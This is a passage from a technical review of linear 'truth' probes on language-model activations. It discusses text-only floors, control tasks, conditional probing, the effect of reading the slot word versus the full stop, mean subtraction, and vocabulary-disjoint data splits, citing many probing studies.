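The floors of 0.99 and 0.97 for *larger_than* and *smaller_than* do not require any knowledge of numbers, only separate weights for the first and last number. If $s$ is a score that rises with the size of the number, "$x$ is larger than $y$" is true exactly when

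$$s(x)-s(y)>0.$$

The classifier can learn each number's score from the labels, because the share of true statements among those that begin with a number indicates its rank. Each number comes first in 44 statements, about 35 of which are in an 80% training portion. Most test statements are therefore new combinations of two numbers that each appear many times in both positions in the training data.

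Single words alone cannot solve the comparisons, because every statement also occurs in reverse with the opposite label. Word pairs supply the missing order. Suppose the software splits "sixty-one" into "sixty" and "one", as many programs do. The following weights on raw counts then classify every *larger_than* statement correctly:

- each tens word gets its value (60 for "sixty"), and each units word gets minus its value (−1 for "one");
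- each pair of "than" and a tens word gets minus twice the value (−140 for "than seventy");
- each pair of a units word and "is" gets twice the value (2 for "one is").

For "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", "sixty" and "seventy" add 60 and 70, and "than seventy" subtracts 140, which gives −10. "One" and "four" subtract 1 and 4, and "one is" adds 2, which gives −3. The total is −13, which equals 61 − 74, and a negative total means "false".

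No such sum works for cities and countries. Suppose a classifier adds a score $a$ for the city and a score $b$ for the country, and outputs "true" when the total is positive. To classify all four combinations of Paris and Lima with France and Peru, it would need

$$a_{\text{Paris}}+b_{\text{France}}>0,\qquad a_{\text{Lima}}+b_{\text{Peru}}>0,$$

$$a_{\text{Paris}}+b_{\text{Peru}}<0,\qquad a_{\text{Lima}}+b_{\text{France}}<0.$$

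The first two inequalities together require the sum of all four scores to be positive, and the last two require the same sum to be negative, so no scores satisfy them all. The country's name is informative only in combination with the city's. A nonlinear classifier could represent the combination, but it would still need information about which country Lima is in, which the other training statements don't contain.

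A classifier can therefore reach high accuracy on *larger_than* using only what the training statements provide, but it needs other information to do so on *cities*. Garg concludes that probes trained and tested on the two number datasets reveal little beyond what is in the text.

### Measuring a probe against the floor

Garg proposes reading a probe's accuracy as a share of the room above the floor, which Garg calls the headroom. In general the room extends up to a ceiling, the highest accuracy that the full input allows. For truth datasets Garg sets the ceiling to 1, because a statement's truth follows from its text together with knowledge of the world. The normalised score is then

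$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}.$$

Suppose a probe is 90% accurate on a dataset with a floor of 60%. It gains 30 of the 40 points available above the floor, so $U = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75$. On a dataset with a floor of 85%, the same accuracy gives only $U = 0.05/0.15 = 0.33$.

Both ends of this scale are approximate. A ceiling of 1 may be too high, which would make $U$ too low. The floor may be too low, which would make $U$ too high, because a better text classifier might score higher using the same words. When a floor is well below chance, Garg compares the raw scores instead of computing $U$.

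The score $U$ is unstable when the floor is close to 1, because the denominator is then tiny. If a probe is right 99% of the time on *larger_than*, $U$ is 0 at the estimated floor of 0.99, 0.67 at 0.97 (the lower end of the interval), and undefined at 1.00. At the estimated floor, an error of one percentage point in the probe's accuracy, or about four statements in a test set of 396, would change $U$ by 1.

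Garg found this problem in published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. The text-only floors were between 0.92 and 0.98. For age, two kinds of probe reached accuracies of 0.98 and 0.96, but their $U$ scores were 0.11 and −0.78. In such cases, Garg recommends comparing the raw accuracies directly.

Text-only scores vary widely in other recent studies that do not use one-word pairs. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to detect when a model gives in to a user who disputes its answer. The probes' AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98, and TF-IDF classifiers reached 0.84 to 0.97 from the text of the responses. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) classified the answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, with 69% accuracy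 from six surface features, such as word count and number of negations, without access to the questions. *The Point of No Return* (2026) found TF-IDF classifiers close to chance at predicting where a model's written reasoning commits to a deceptive or an honest course, while activations carried a useful signal.

### What a floor cannot show

A high floor, like an imbalance in the word counts, shows that the dataset permits a shortcut, not that the probe uses it. In *larger_than*, a probe could reach nearly perfect accuracy from either the identity of the two numbers or a separate signal for truth, so its accuracy doesn't show which one its direction follows. Garg makes the same point about the user attributes, where neither the published accuracies nor the high floors show whether the chatbot represents its user. Separating a shortcut from the signal of interest requires data on which they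 make different predictions. One way to get such data is to compare across datasets, as Garg does, because cues learned from one set of sentences often fail or reverse on another.

A low floor does not rule out a shortcut either, because a text classifier has to learn every word from scratch, whereas a language model's word vectors already place similar words close together. To a whole-word classifier, "France" is as different from "Germany" as it is from "Tuesday". Suppose a dataset's true statements mostly end in European countries and its false ones mostly end in African countries, with so many countries that few occur more than once. A whole-word classifier would learn little from the training countries that applied to the test countries, so the floor would be low. A probe could still score well without using the city, by learning a direction that separates European from African countries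 and applying it to countries that were not in its training data. Classifiers that use character sequences close only part of this gap, since most countries on the same continent have little spelling in common.

A stricter baseline is a probe on the embedding layer, whose vectors do not yet reflect any context. The slot word's embedding encodes information about the word itself, including its similarity to other words, but not whether it fits the sentence. If a probe on this vector predicts truth, the slot word alone is enough to predict it. The baseline has to use the slot word's position, because a full stop has the same embedding in every statement unless the model also adds position information there. This baseline requires access to the model, whereas anyone with the statements, labels and split can compute Garg's TF-IDF floors for a published probe.

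A probe that scores far above both baselines may still not track truth. Garg describes the headroom above the baselines as what the model adds through knowledge from its training or through computation. The two rival explanations, association and probability, also draw on knowledge from training. Both depend on the combination of city and country, so they don't raise the baselines, but either could give a probe high accuracy on *cities*.

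### Control tasks

A text-only baseline measures what the words reveal about the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure how easily a probe can memorise labels for individual words. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activation vector of each word and predicts one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they assign every distinct word a random tag and use that tag wherever the word occurs, regardless of context. They then train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these random tags. Because the tags have no linguistic pattern, the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

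$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. On its first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about the activations than the linear probe's, because it could have memorised any set of tags nearly as well. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags.

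Control tasks also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate on the real tags (96.6%) than one on the first layer, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read there because the layer is closer to the input.

For one-word pairs, the equivalent control would give each slot word a random label, so that every statement about France might count as "true" and every statement about Peru as "false". A linear probe could do very well on this task, because a linear classifier with a constant term can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions. There are about 200 countries, while the activation vectors of an 8-billion-parameter model have 4,096 dimensions. If the activations encode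 the countries in sufficiently different directions, the probe can memorise any labels for them. Memorisation is harder with part-of-speech data, which contain far more distinct words than a vector has dimensions. The high selectivity of linear probes in Hewitt and Liang's experiments therefore may not carry over to truth datasets with few slot words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common label for new words. The objection is weaker for one-word pairs, because the shortcut in question is a lookup table for slot words.

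Another criticism is that control accuracy reflects both the probe's ability to memorise and how accessible word identity is in the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. If the control measured only the probe's ability to memorise, the source of the vectors should not matter. Measuring both together is useful for studying the token-identity shortcut, which depends on both. A high control accuracy would show that a probe could use the slot word at that layer and position, and a low one would make the shortcut a less likely explanation.

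Random labels work less well as a control when a direction is not trained on the data used to test it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. Each direction is the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, and is applied unchanged to a separate test set. Noël found that surface form alone largely separates the two classes in that test set, because one contains synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other contains real user requests. Randomising the labels would not expose this, so Noël also scored directions built to carry no information about evaluation. They reproduced a substantial fraction of each published score. Mass-mean probes for truth are also differences of averages, so a similar control would suit them when they are applied to a new dataset.

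### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's accuracy from a probe's can understate what the activations add. Suppose a baseline that sees only the slot word classifies 80% of statements correctly. Suppose also that a layer of the model has lost the slot word's identity but encodes whether each of the remaining 20% of statements is true or false, with no signal for the others. A probe on this layer classifies that 20% correctly and guesses on the rest, so with balanced labels its accuracy is 20% + 40% = 60%. Subtraction gives −20 points, even though the layer has the correct label for every statement the baseline gets wrong.

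Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe the baseline's information as well. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, join the baseline vector $B$ and the activation vector $\phi(X)$ into one longer vector and train a probe on it. They then train another probe on $B$ followed by zeros, and compute

$$\mathrm{Perf}\big([B;\phi(X)]\big)-\mathrm{Perf}\big([B;\mathbf{0}]\big),$$

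where Perf is the probe's performance on separate evaluation data. In the example, the joint probe can use the layer's signal where there is one and the slot word everywhere else. It classifies every statement correctly, and the difference is +20 points.

If Perf is the negative log loss, the difference estimates how much usable information the activations add to the baseline, where "usable" means that the chosen type of probe, here a linear one, can extract it. This restriction is necessary because the original sentence contains at least as much information about the label as any activation vector computed from it, and a model can only make that information easier to extract.

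Hewitt and colleagues used the embedding layer as the baseline $B$. For coarse part-of-speech tags in ELMo, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline between the layers came from information that the embeddings already provided. In the twelve-layer RoBERTa model, part-of-speech information beyond the embeddings also persisted into deeper layers than plain subtraction suggested. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend across layers.

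On one-word pairs, with the slot word's embedding as $B$, the method would measure whether the activations help a probe predict truth when it already receives that embedding. A positive result would show that the layer contains usable information beyond the slot word's identity. A truth probe trained on the activations alone might still not use that information, because it is a different classifier from the joint probe and has different weights.

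The size of the gain also depends on how much the baseline leaves to explain. Garg showed this with small models trained to combine the results of simulated studies. When the simulated data contained less information about a hidden quantity, the conditional gain, measured as a share of variance explained, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33, and the models recovered about 95% of it in both cases. Garg therefore divides the conditional gain by the headroom. In the example above, a gain of 20 points over a floor of 80% uses all the headroom, so the score is 1. The formula for $U$ instead gives −1 because it uses the activation probe's own accuracy of 60%.

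## What changes when the probe reads the substituted word or the full stop

At the embedding layer, a probe can learn from the slot word but not from the full stop, which is the same in every statement. In later layers, both positions contain information about the whole sentence, but that information reaches them in different ways, and the choice of position affects how easily a probe can use the slot word's identity.

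### Why researchers read the last token

Researchers usually probe the last token because only its vector can reflect the whole statement. Poulis and colleagues end every statement with a full stop, but in other datasets the last token depends on whether the researchers add one. Marks and Tegmark added a full stop to each of their CounterFact statements, such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish." Without it, the last token would have been "Swedish" or the final piece of that word.

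Each layer of these models adds two things to the vector at a position. The attention step brings in information from that position and earlier ones, and the feed-forward step transforms the information already there. Take a one-word pair whose slot word comes last, and write $\Delta$ for the true sentence's value minus the false sentence's at the same position. After $L$ layers the two vectors differ by

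$$\Delta h^{(L)}=\Delta h^{(0)}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(\Delta a^{(l)}+\Delta f^{(l)}\big),$$

where $a^{(l)}$ is the attention contribution of layer $l$ and $f^{(l)}$ the feed-forward contribution. At the slot word, $\Delta h^{(0)}=e(w_T)-e(w_F)$, the difference between the two words' embeddings. At the full stop, $\Delta h^{(0)}=0$. The feed-forward step gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so the first difference at the full stop has to come from attention to the slot word.

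A difference at the full stop could arise because attention carries over the substituted word's identity, such as "France" rather than "Peru", or the result of comparing that word with the city. The model can already make this comparison at the substituted word because the city comes earlier in the sentence.

### The same pairs with and without a full stop

In July 2026, Vicidomini measured the effect of the full stop in six small models, using one-word pairs from CounterFact. The study compares a full linear probe (logistic regression on the whole vector) with a single axis. To find the axis, Vicidomini subtracts the false sentence's vector from the true one's in every pair and takes the dominant direction of these differences. Vicidomini uses the labels only to decide which end of the axis means "true". The gap between their AUROCs measures how much of the usable signal the full probe finds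 outside that one direction.

At the embedding layer, the AUROC averaged 0.534 without the full stop and 0.500 with it. The full stop has the same embedding in every statement, so every statement gets the same score and the AUROC must be 0.500. A curve that starts at 0.5 therefore confirms that the software read the intended token, but it does not show what a probe uses in later layers.

The AUROC of 0.534 is a small effect. The six models ranged from 0.480 to 0.549, and Vicidomini puts the sampling error of a single AUROC at about 0.022 for 250 pairs, so even the highest value is about two standard errors above chance. The 0.534 is also consistent with the near-chance text-only floor that Garg found for CounterFact. But Vicidomini's layer-by-layer AUROCs usually refer to the single axis, which follows the largest differences between words whether or not those differences predict the label.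 A logistic regression on the same embeddings might have found a stronger cue.

The apparent geometry changed much more. The gap between the full probe and the axis averaged 0.094 with the full stop and 0.016 without it. Without the full stop, the gap was zero in one model and negative in another. A researcher who omitted the full stop could have concluded that these models represent truth along a single direction. Vicidomini attributes the one-dimensional result to the identity of the final word, which "occupies a single direction of embedding space".

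This explanation is only partly convincing. If word identity alone separated true from false sentences, the AUROC at the embedding layer would be high, but it is close to chance. Later layers may instead build a strong signal at the slot word of how well the word fits or how predictable it was, which both the axis and the full probe would pick up. The gap can also shrink because the full probe gets worse. Whatever the cause, the comparison shows that a conclusion about geometry can depend on whether the probe reads the slot word or the full stop, even when the slot words themselves give almost no direct cue to truth.

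The fitted direction also changed. The axes with and without the full stop had a cosine of 0.474, an angle of about 62 degrees. Two random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the axes still have a good deal in common, although Vicidomini describes the change as an almost complete rotation. Vicidomini also fitted a separate axis for each type of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a country's continent, and computed the cosines between them. The pattern of these cosines was similar with and without the full stop, with a correlation of 0.775.

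To check whether this pattern came from the words themselves, Vicidomini examined the embedding layer again using the full stop. All 528 cosines between the axes of 33 types of fact were exactly 1. Every pair difference is zero at that layer, so there is no direction to find, and the software presumably returned the same default vector each time. The cosines therefore don't support Vicidomini's conclusion that the layers above build the pattern. An early layer is more informative, because differences have begun to reach the full stop. There, the patterns of different models were almost uncorrelated (0.027 on average), while at the layer with the best truth signal the correlation was 0.554 higher on average. So the pattern does form in the later layers, but attention could be bringing in information about the slot words in those same layers.

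Vicidomini's other measurements fit the expectation that attention supplies the signal at the full stop. In all 14 models of the wider study, the attention contribution at the best layer separated true from false sentences better than the feed-forward contribution did. In Gemma-2-2b, for example, the AUROCs were 0.895 for attention and 0.815 for feed-forward. This doesn't show whether attention carried the identity of the substituted word or information about whether the sentence was true. All the models had fewer than four billion parameters, and all these measurements come from CounterFact.

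### Where patching located the relevant states

Marks and Tegmark chose their readout position with a patching experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request to complete the label. They also ran the model on a version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and stored its activations. They then reran the false version many times, each time replacing the activation vector at one token and layer with the one stored from the true version. They recorded how much each replacement raised the log probability of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE".

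Three groups of vectors mattered: those at the city, those at the statement's last word and full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to output the label. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the second group stores a representation of the statement's truth, and they trained their probes on its last position. For LLaMA-2-13B, they used the full stop at layer 15.

The two versions name different cities, but the slot word is "Canada" in both. Replacing the vector at "Canada" must therefore change the model's answer through something other than the slot word. That could be information about whether the statement is true, the identity of the city copied forward, or the association between Toronto and Canada. The experiment tests what the model uses, but a probe trained at the same position may use other information in the vector, including the slot word.

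When Marks and Tegmark read activations at the last word instead of the full stop, the directions of greatest variation sometimes captured the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. These directions come from principal component analysis, which ignores the truth labels, so the clusters show that word identity accounts for much of the variation, not that a trained probe would rely on it. In *cities*, each word appears in nearly as many true statements as false ones, so relying on word identity would do little to improve a probe's accuracy.

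Clusters can still lower a probe's accuracy. If the probe's direction is not at right angles to the difference between "China" and other countries, every statement about China gets a higher or lower score than it should, and no single threshold works for all countries.

The full stop is not always the right place for a probe to read. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, information about the whole statement gathered at the full stop. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this happened for *cities* but not for the Spanish translations in *sp_en_trans*.

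### How much of the word reaches the end

Both statements end in the same full stop, so a probe that reads the full stop doesn't receive the substituted word's embedding directly. Attention can still copy information about the word to that position, though. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, measured such copying in arithmetic word problems. Merin built 137 families of ten prompts each from 77 school maths questions. The prompts in a family differed only in the last digit of one number, and the probes had to identify that digit from the vector at the prompt's last token.

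A standard probe, which receives one prompt's vector at a time, was right 12% to 27% of the time in four models, compared with 10% by chance. Merin also trained a probe on vectors after subtracting the family's average, which left only the effect of the digit. That probe's accuracy averaged between 79% and 88% in three of the models and reached 92% to 97% in the fourth. The digit was present at the last token, but its effect was small compared with the variation between questions. Even after about 45,000 training questions, the best standard probe reached only 52%. A colour word in an irrelevant added sentence left an equally clear trace, so the effect was not limited to numbers the problem needed.

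Most one-word pairs have far less varied contexts than these word problems. In *cities*, only the city and the country vary. Merin also tested bare additions, where the prompts differ only in their numbers, and a standard probe identified both numbers with 96% to 100% accuracy. Truth datasets with a fixed template are more like these additions, and their full stop comes directly after the slot word. An ordinary linear probe can therefore probably read the slot word from the full stop, although Merin did not test true and false statements. Moving the probe to the full stop does not change the word counts, so a probe that can read the slot word there can still use any imbalance in them.

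Merin proposes a test for whether a vector contains more than copies of the input words. Suppose the vector at the full stop is the sum of a part that depends on the city and a part that depends on the country, $f(c)+g(w)$. A linear probe with weights $\beta$ then gives the score

$$\beta^{\top}f(c)+\beta^{\top}g(w),$$

which is one number for the city plus one for the country. A linear classifier that receives only the identities of the two words can produce any such score. Merin calls its accuracy the copy ceiling and treats only accuracy above it as evidence that the model combined its inputs.

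For *cities*, the ceiling is low because separate scores for the city and the country cannot solve the task. Poulis and colleagues' probe on statements of this form, read at the full stop, is nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32. If the slot words are close to balanced, copied words alone cannot explain that result, and the model must have combined the city with the country by layer 4, though this could as easily be an association as a judgement of truth. For *larger_than*, separate scores are enough to solve the task, so the ceiling is close to 100% and the test is uninformative.

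The last token's vector can also contain information that the text never states. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts asking for the capital of the country where a named city is located. A simple classifier could identify the unnamed country at the last token with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Yet replacing the whole vector there with one from a prompt about another country did not change the model's answer at any layer tested up to layer 20. The full stop in "The city of Paris is in Peru." might likewise contain information about both Peru and France, whether or not the model uses either at that point.

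### Reading the answer itself

Research on errors in a model's own answers, by contrast, favours reading the answer itself over the last token. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier finding that probes detect errors best at the exact answer token. Asked for the capital of South Carolina, for example, a model may reply with a long sentence that begins "It is Columbia", where the exact answer token is "Columbia" and the last token is far away. The exact answer token corresponds to the slot word, so the signal is strongest at the position that starts from the word's own embedding. In one-word pairs the full stop usually comes directly after the slot word, so the advantage of reading the word itself is probably smaller.

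Luo and colleagues used linear probes on 12 models and four question-answering datasets to investigate where the signal at the answer token comes from. They blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", in every layer up to the probed one. They call the probe predictions that changed question-anchored and those that did not change answer-anchored. Because the change itself defines the groups, they needed a separate check, so they ran the model on its answer without the question. The probe's outputs stayed almost the same for the answer-anchored group but shifted substantially for the question-anchored group.

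For part of the data, the probe gives nearly the same output with or without the question. Luo and colleagues interpret this as evidence of truthfulness in the answer itself, but a probe that had learned which answers tend to be wrong would behave the same way. Answer-anchored cases more often involved less popular people and places, and the models answered them less accurately, so a rare name might itself be the cue. The wording of the rest of the answer could also help the probe. The experiment shows that these predictions do not depend on the question, but it doesn't isolate which feature of the answer the probe uses.

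One-word pairs would allow a sharper version of the test. A researcher could block attention to the city in every statement, such as "Paris" in "The city of Paris is in France." If the probe still separated true statements from false ones, it would have to be using the substituted word, here "France", since the template is the same throughout.

### Using more than one token

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) object to the assumption that the last token contains the whole truth signal. A signal that arises earlier may not survive to the full stop, and researchers do not know in advance which token is most informative. They also found that probes trained on last tokens make confident predictions at words such as "the" and "city", before the statement has made any claim.

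Their alternative starts from the vectors of all the tokens in a statement, with a single label for the whole set. A first linear classifier finds the tokens that best indicate the label. The method then marks the highest-scoring tokens as positive examples, but only if they belong to the part of the statement that determines whether it is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." A second classifier learns from the individual tokens with these new labels.

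For one-word pairs, this restriction concentrates the positive examples on the slot word, so a probe can more easily use that word's identity if the word counts are unbalanced. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also include a third class of statements that are neither true nor false and contain invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A classifier reading the slot word could recognise this class from the unfamiliar name alone.

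Averaging over all tokens is simpler. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared it with training probes on the last token or on all tokens separately. They chose averaging because it transferred best between several kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. But they tested all three versions on averages, which may have favoured the probe trained on averages. Their statements also vary more than one-word pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how averaging affects the token-identity shortcut.

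In a one-word pair, the tokens before the slot word have the same vectors in both sentences. If the slot word is a single token followed by a full stop, the averages over $n$ tokens differ by

$$\Delta\bar h=\frac{1}{n}\big(\Delta h_{\text{slot}}+\Delta h_{\text{stop}}\big).$$

Averaging therefore reintroduces the slot word's embedding. Dividing by $n$ shrinks the embedding difference and any truth signal at these two positions by the same factor.

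| Tokens given to the probe | Difference within a pair at the embedding layer |
|---|---|
| Slot word | $e(w_T)-e(w_F)$ |
| Full stop | 0 |
| End-of-turn token | 0 |
| Average of all $n$ tokens | $\big(e(w_T)-e(w_F)\big)/n$ |
| All tokens separately | $e(w_T)-e(w_F)$ at the slot word, 0 elsewhere |

When a probe is trained on each token as a separate example, the shared tokens at the start of the sentence appear once labelled true and once labelled false. These tokens can't help the probe separate the classes, and only pull its predictions on them towards 0.5.

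The end-of-turn token, which closes a message in a chat model, is the same in both sentences, so it removes the embedding difference just as a full stop does. It is slightly further from the slot word, but Merin's results at the end of much longer prompts suggest that distance alone does not remove copied words.

Another option is to make the substitution earlier in the sentence. Vicidomini proposes arithmetic pairs such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4", where only the operator changes. The last token would then be identical within each pair even without a full stop, although attention could still copy the operator to it.

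### Subtracting each word's mean

Instead of changing the position, a researcher can try to remove the slot word from the vectors. The procedure is to average the activations of all statements that contain a given slot word and subtract this average from each of them. In a simplified model, a statement with slot word $w$ has the vector

$$x=u(w)+y\,t+r,$$

where $u(w)$ depends only on the word, $t$ is the truth direction, $y$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $r$ is everything else. Suppose that $r$ averages to zero for each word, and that a share $\pi_w$ of the statements with the word is true. The word's mean is then $u(w)+(2\pi_w-1)\,t$, and subtracting it leaves

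$$x-m(w)=\big(y-(2\pi_w-1)\big)\,t+r.$$

Subtracting each word's average removes the term $u(w)$. If half of the word's statements are true, the truth signal is intact. If 90% are true, the true statements keep only $0.2\,t$ and the false ones get $-1.8\,t$. The signs are still right, but the true statements are now close to the boundary and easy to misclassify. If all of them are true, no signal remains. Subtracting the midpoint between the word's true average and its false average would avoid this distortion, but it requires labels and at least one true and one false statement for the word.

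This procedure has a precedent in contrast-consistent search, the method that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It looks for a truth direction without using labels. Each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", appears once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The method learns to give each answer a probability of being true, and it rewards confident predictions in which the two probabilities add up to about 1. A direction that merely separates "Yes" from "No" would satisfy both requirements. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the two groups separately before the search. For the "Yes" group,

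$$\tilde x^{+}=\frac{x^{+}-\mu^{+}}{\sigma^{+}},$$

where $\mu^{+}$ and $\sigma^{+}$ are the mean and standard deviation of all vectors in that group. The "No" group gets the same treatment with its own mean and standard deviation, and the two groups then no longer form separate clusters. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) describes the purpose in the same way, as removing the prominent feature of which answer ends the text.

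In the simplified model, subtracting the group means removes the answer word and keeps the truth signal if "Yes" is correct for half of the questions, because each group is then half true. If "Yes" were correct for every question, the subtraction would also remove the truth signal.

Normalisation removes only what the members of a group have in common. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent feature that remains may not be knowledge, and adds a clustering step to remove other features. In one-word pairs, subtracting the mean for "China" does not remove the association between "Beijing" and "China", which also depends on the city. In the simplified model, $r$ then differs systematically between true and false statements, and a probe can use it.

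Contrast-consistent search also has only two groups, each with as many statements as there are questions. A slot word often appears in far fewer statements. Some of the English words in *sp_en_trans* occur only once, and subtracting the mean of that one statement from itself leaves a vector of zeros. A word that is absent from the training data has no training mean, so the researcher would have to estimate one from unlabelled statements that contain it.

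## Testing on words the probe has not seen

Researchers can train the probe on some slot words and test it on others, instead of changing what it reads. A probe that has only memorised which words tend to appear in true statements will have near-chance accuracy on new words. Researchers who study relations between words introduced this test about a decade ago for much the same problem.

### Lexical memorisation

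In 2015, Levy and co-authors studied classifiers trained to decide whether one word names a category that includes another, as "animal" includes "cat". The classifiers received a vector for each word and learned from labelled pairs. Levy and co-authors found that such classifiers mostly learn which words are typical categories, not how the two words are related, and called this lexical memorisation. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, give the example of training data that contain (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), all labelled positive. A classifier trained on these pairs can accept any pair that ends in "animal", whatever the first word is.

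Levy and co-authors proposed splitting the vocabulary so that training and test pairs share no words. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan compared this kind of split with a random one on 70,679 word pairs, about a fifth of them positive. They report F1, which combines the share of accepted pairs that are positive with the share of positive pairs that the method accepts.

| Method | Random split | Vocabulary-disjoint split |
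|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the two word vectors | 0.746 | 0.637 |
| Neural network on sentence patterns linking the words | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| Neural network on patterns and word vectors | 0.901 | 0.700 |
| Logistic regression on sentence patterns | 0.589 | 0.556 |
| SLQS, a formula based on word statistics | 0.589 | 0.464 |

Adding word vectors to the neural network raised its score by 14 points on the random split but by only 4 on the disjoint one, which suggests that much of their benefit came from words the network had already seen. SLQS, which uses labelled pairs only to tune a few settings, had almost nothing to memorise. Yet it lost 12.5 points on the disjoint split, slightly more than the classifier on word vectors. Something else must have made the disjoint split harder, and it may account for part of the other drops. The trained methods also had fewer training pairs on the disjoint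 split, 20,335 instead of 49,475.

Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) followed up on four other datasets in *Hypernyms under Siege* and found that performance did not fall dramatically when the training and test sets shared no words. They suggest that Levy and co-authors saw large drops because their training sets were small. Levy and co-authors' split discarded about half of the pairs and divided the rest equally between training and test, while the 2016 split discarded about 30% and used roughly 90% of the rest for training.

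If classifiers still work on new words, they cannot merely be memorising a list. *Hypernyms under Siege* proposes that they learn which regions of the vector space contain typical categories. For example, "device" occurred in the training data of one dataset and "appliance" in the test data. The two words have similar vectors, so a classifier that accepts any pair ending in "device" will tend to accept pairs ending in "appliance" too.

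To test whether the classifiers used the relation between the words, the same study made negatives such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon) by giving the first word of each correct pair a category from another pair. The best classifier accepted 121 of the 139 new pairs as correct, and its average precision over the 100 top-ranked pairs fell from 0.995 to 0.575, while the best untrained measure's rose slightly, from 0.818 to 0.882. Statement pairs that differ by one word already include this test, because a false statement such as "The city of Lima is in France" combines a subject with a value that is true of another subject. The test stops working only when some values are more common in true statements than in false ones.

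Vocabulary-disjoint splits soon became a standard option in this field. *HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016) includes 2,616 rated word pairs, with both a random and a vocabulary-disjoint split.

### Four ways to split the same statements

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, recommends repeating an evaluation with data held out at the level the claim implies, such as whole patients instead of single images. A marked drop in performance indicates that the original split tested an easier problem. For pairs of statements that differ by one word, researchers can hold out single statements (rows), pairs, subjects or slot words.

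Suppose a dataset covers eight cities, two each in France, Peru, India and Kenya. Each city has two true-false pairs, one worded like "The city of Paris is in France" and the other like "Paris is located in France". For each split, the table gives a statement that can still be in the training data when "The city of Paris is in France" is in the test data.

| Split by | Possible training statement | What the probe could use |
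|---|---|---|
| Row | "The city of Paris is in Peru" (false) | Near-copy with the opposite label |
| Pair | "Paris is located in France" (true) | Memorised combination of city and country |
| Subject | "The city of Lyon is in France" (true) | How often "France" is true |
| Slot word | "The city of Lima is in Peru" (true) | Resemblance between France and the training countries |

A pair-grouped split is easy to make. *Judging by the Cover*, for example, keeps the true and false answers to each of its 790 questions in the same part of the data. In *cities*, every city has only one pair, so splitting by pair also splits by subject. The choice between the two matters in datasets that include several facts about each subject or several wordings of each fact.

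*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared two ways of splitting the data for probes that detect a model's errors in answering questions about scientists. The dataset has several questions about each person. When all the questions about a person were kept in either the training set or the test set, a small neural network scored 0.765 on Llama, 0.681 on Mistral and 0.713 on Qwen. With an ordinary split, it scored 0.904, 0.867 and 0.863. The network may have learned facts about particular people, but part of the increase could also be because the ordinary split was scored on a single test set instead of with cross-validation. Another type of probe scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher with the ordinary split, so the effect of splitting by person seems to depend heavily on the probe.

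Splitting the data by row, pair or subject does not lower the accuracy of a probe that has memorised slot words. In the four-country example where the slot word alone gives 70% accuracy, a lookup table of countries still gets about 70% on test data under any of these splits, because "China" appears more often in true statements than in false ones in both the training and test data. Only a split by slot word reduces the table's accuracy to 50%.

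### Why a row-level split can push accuracy below chance

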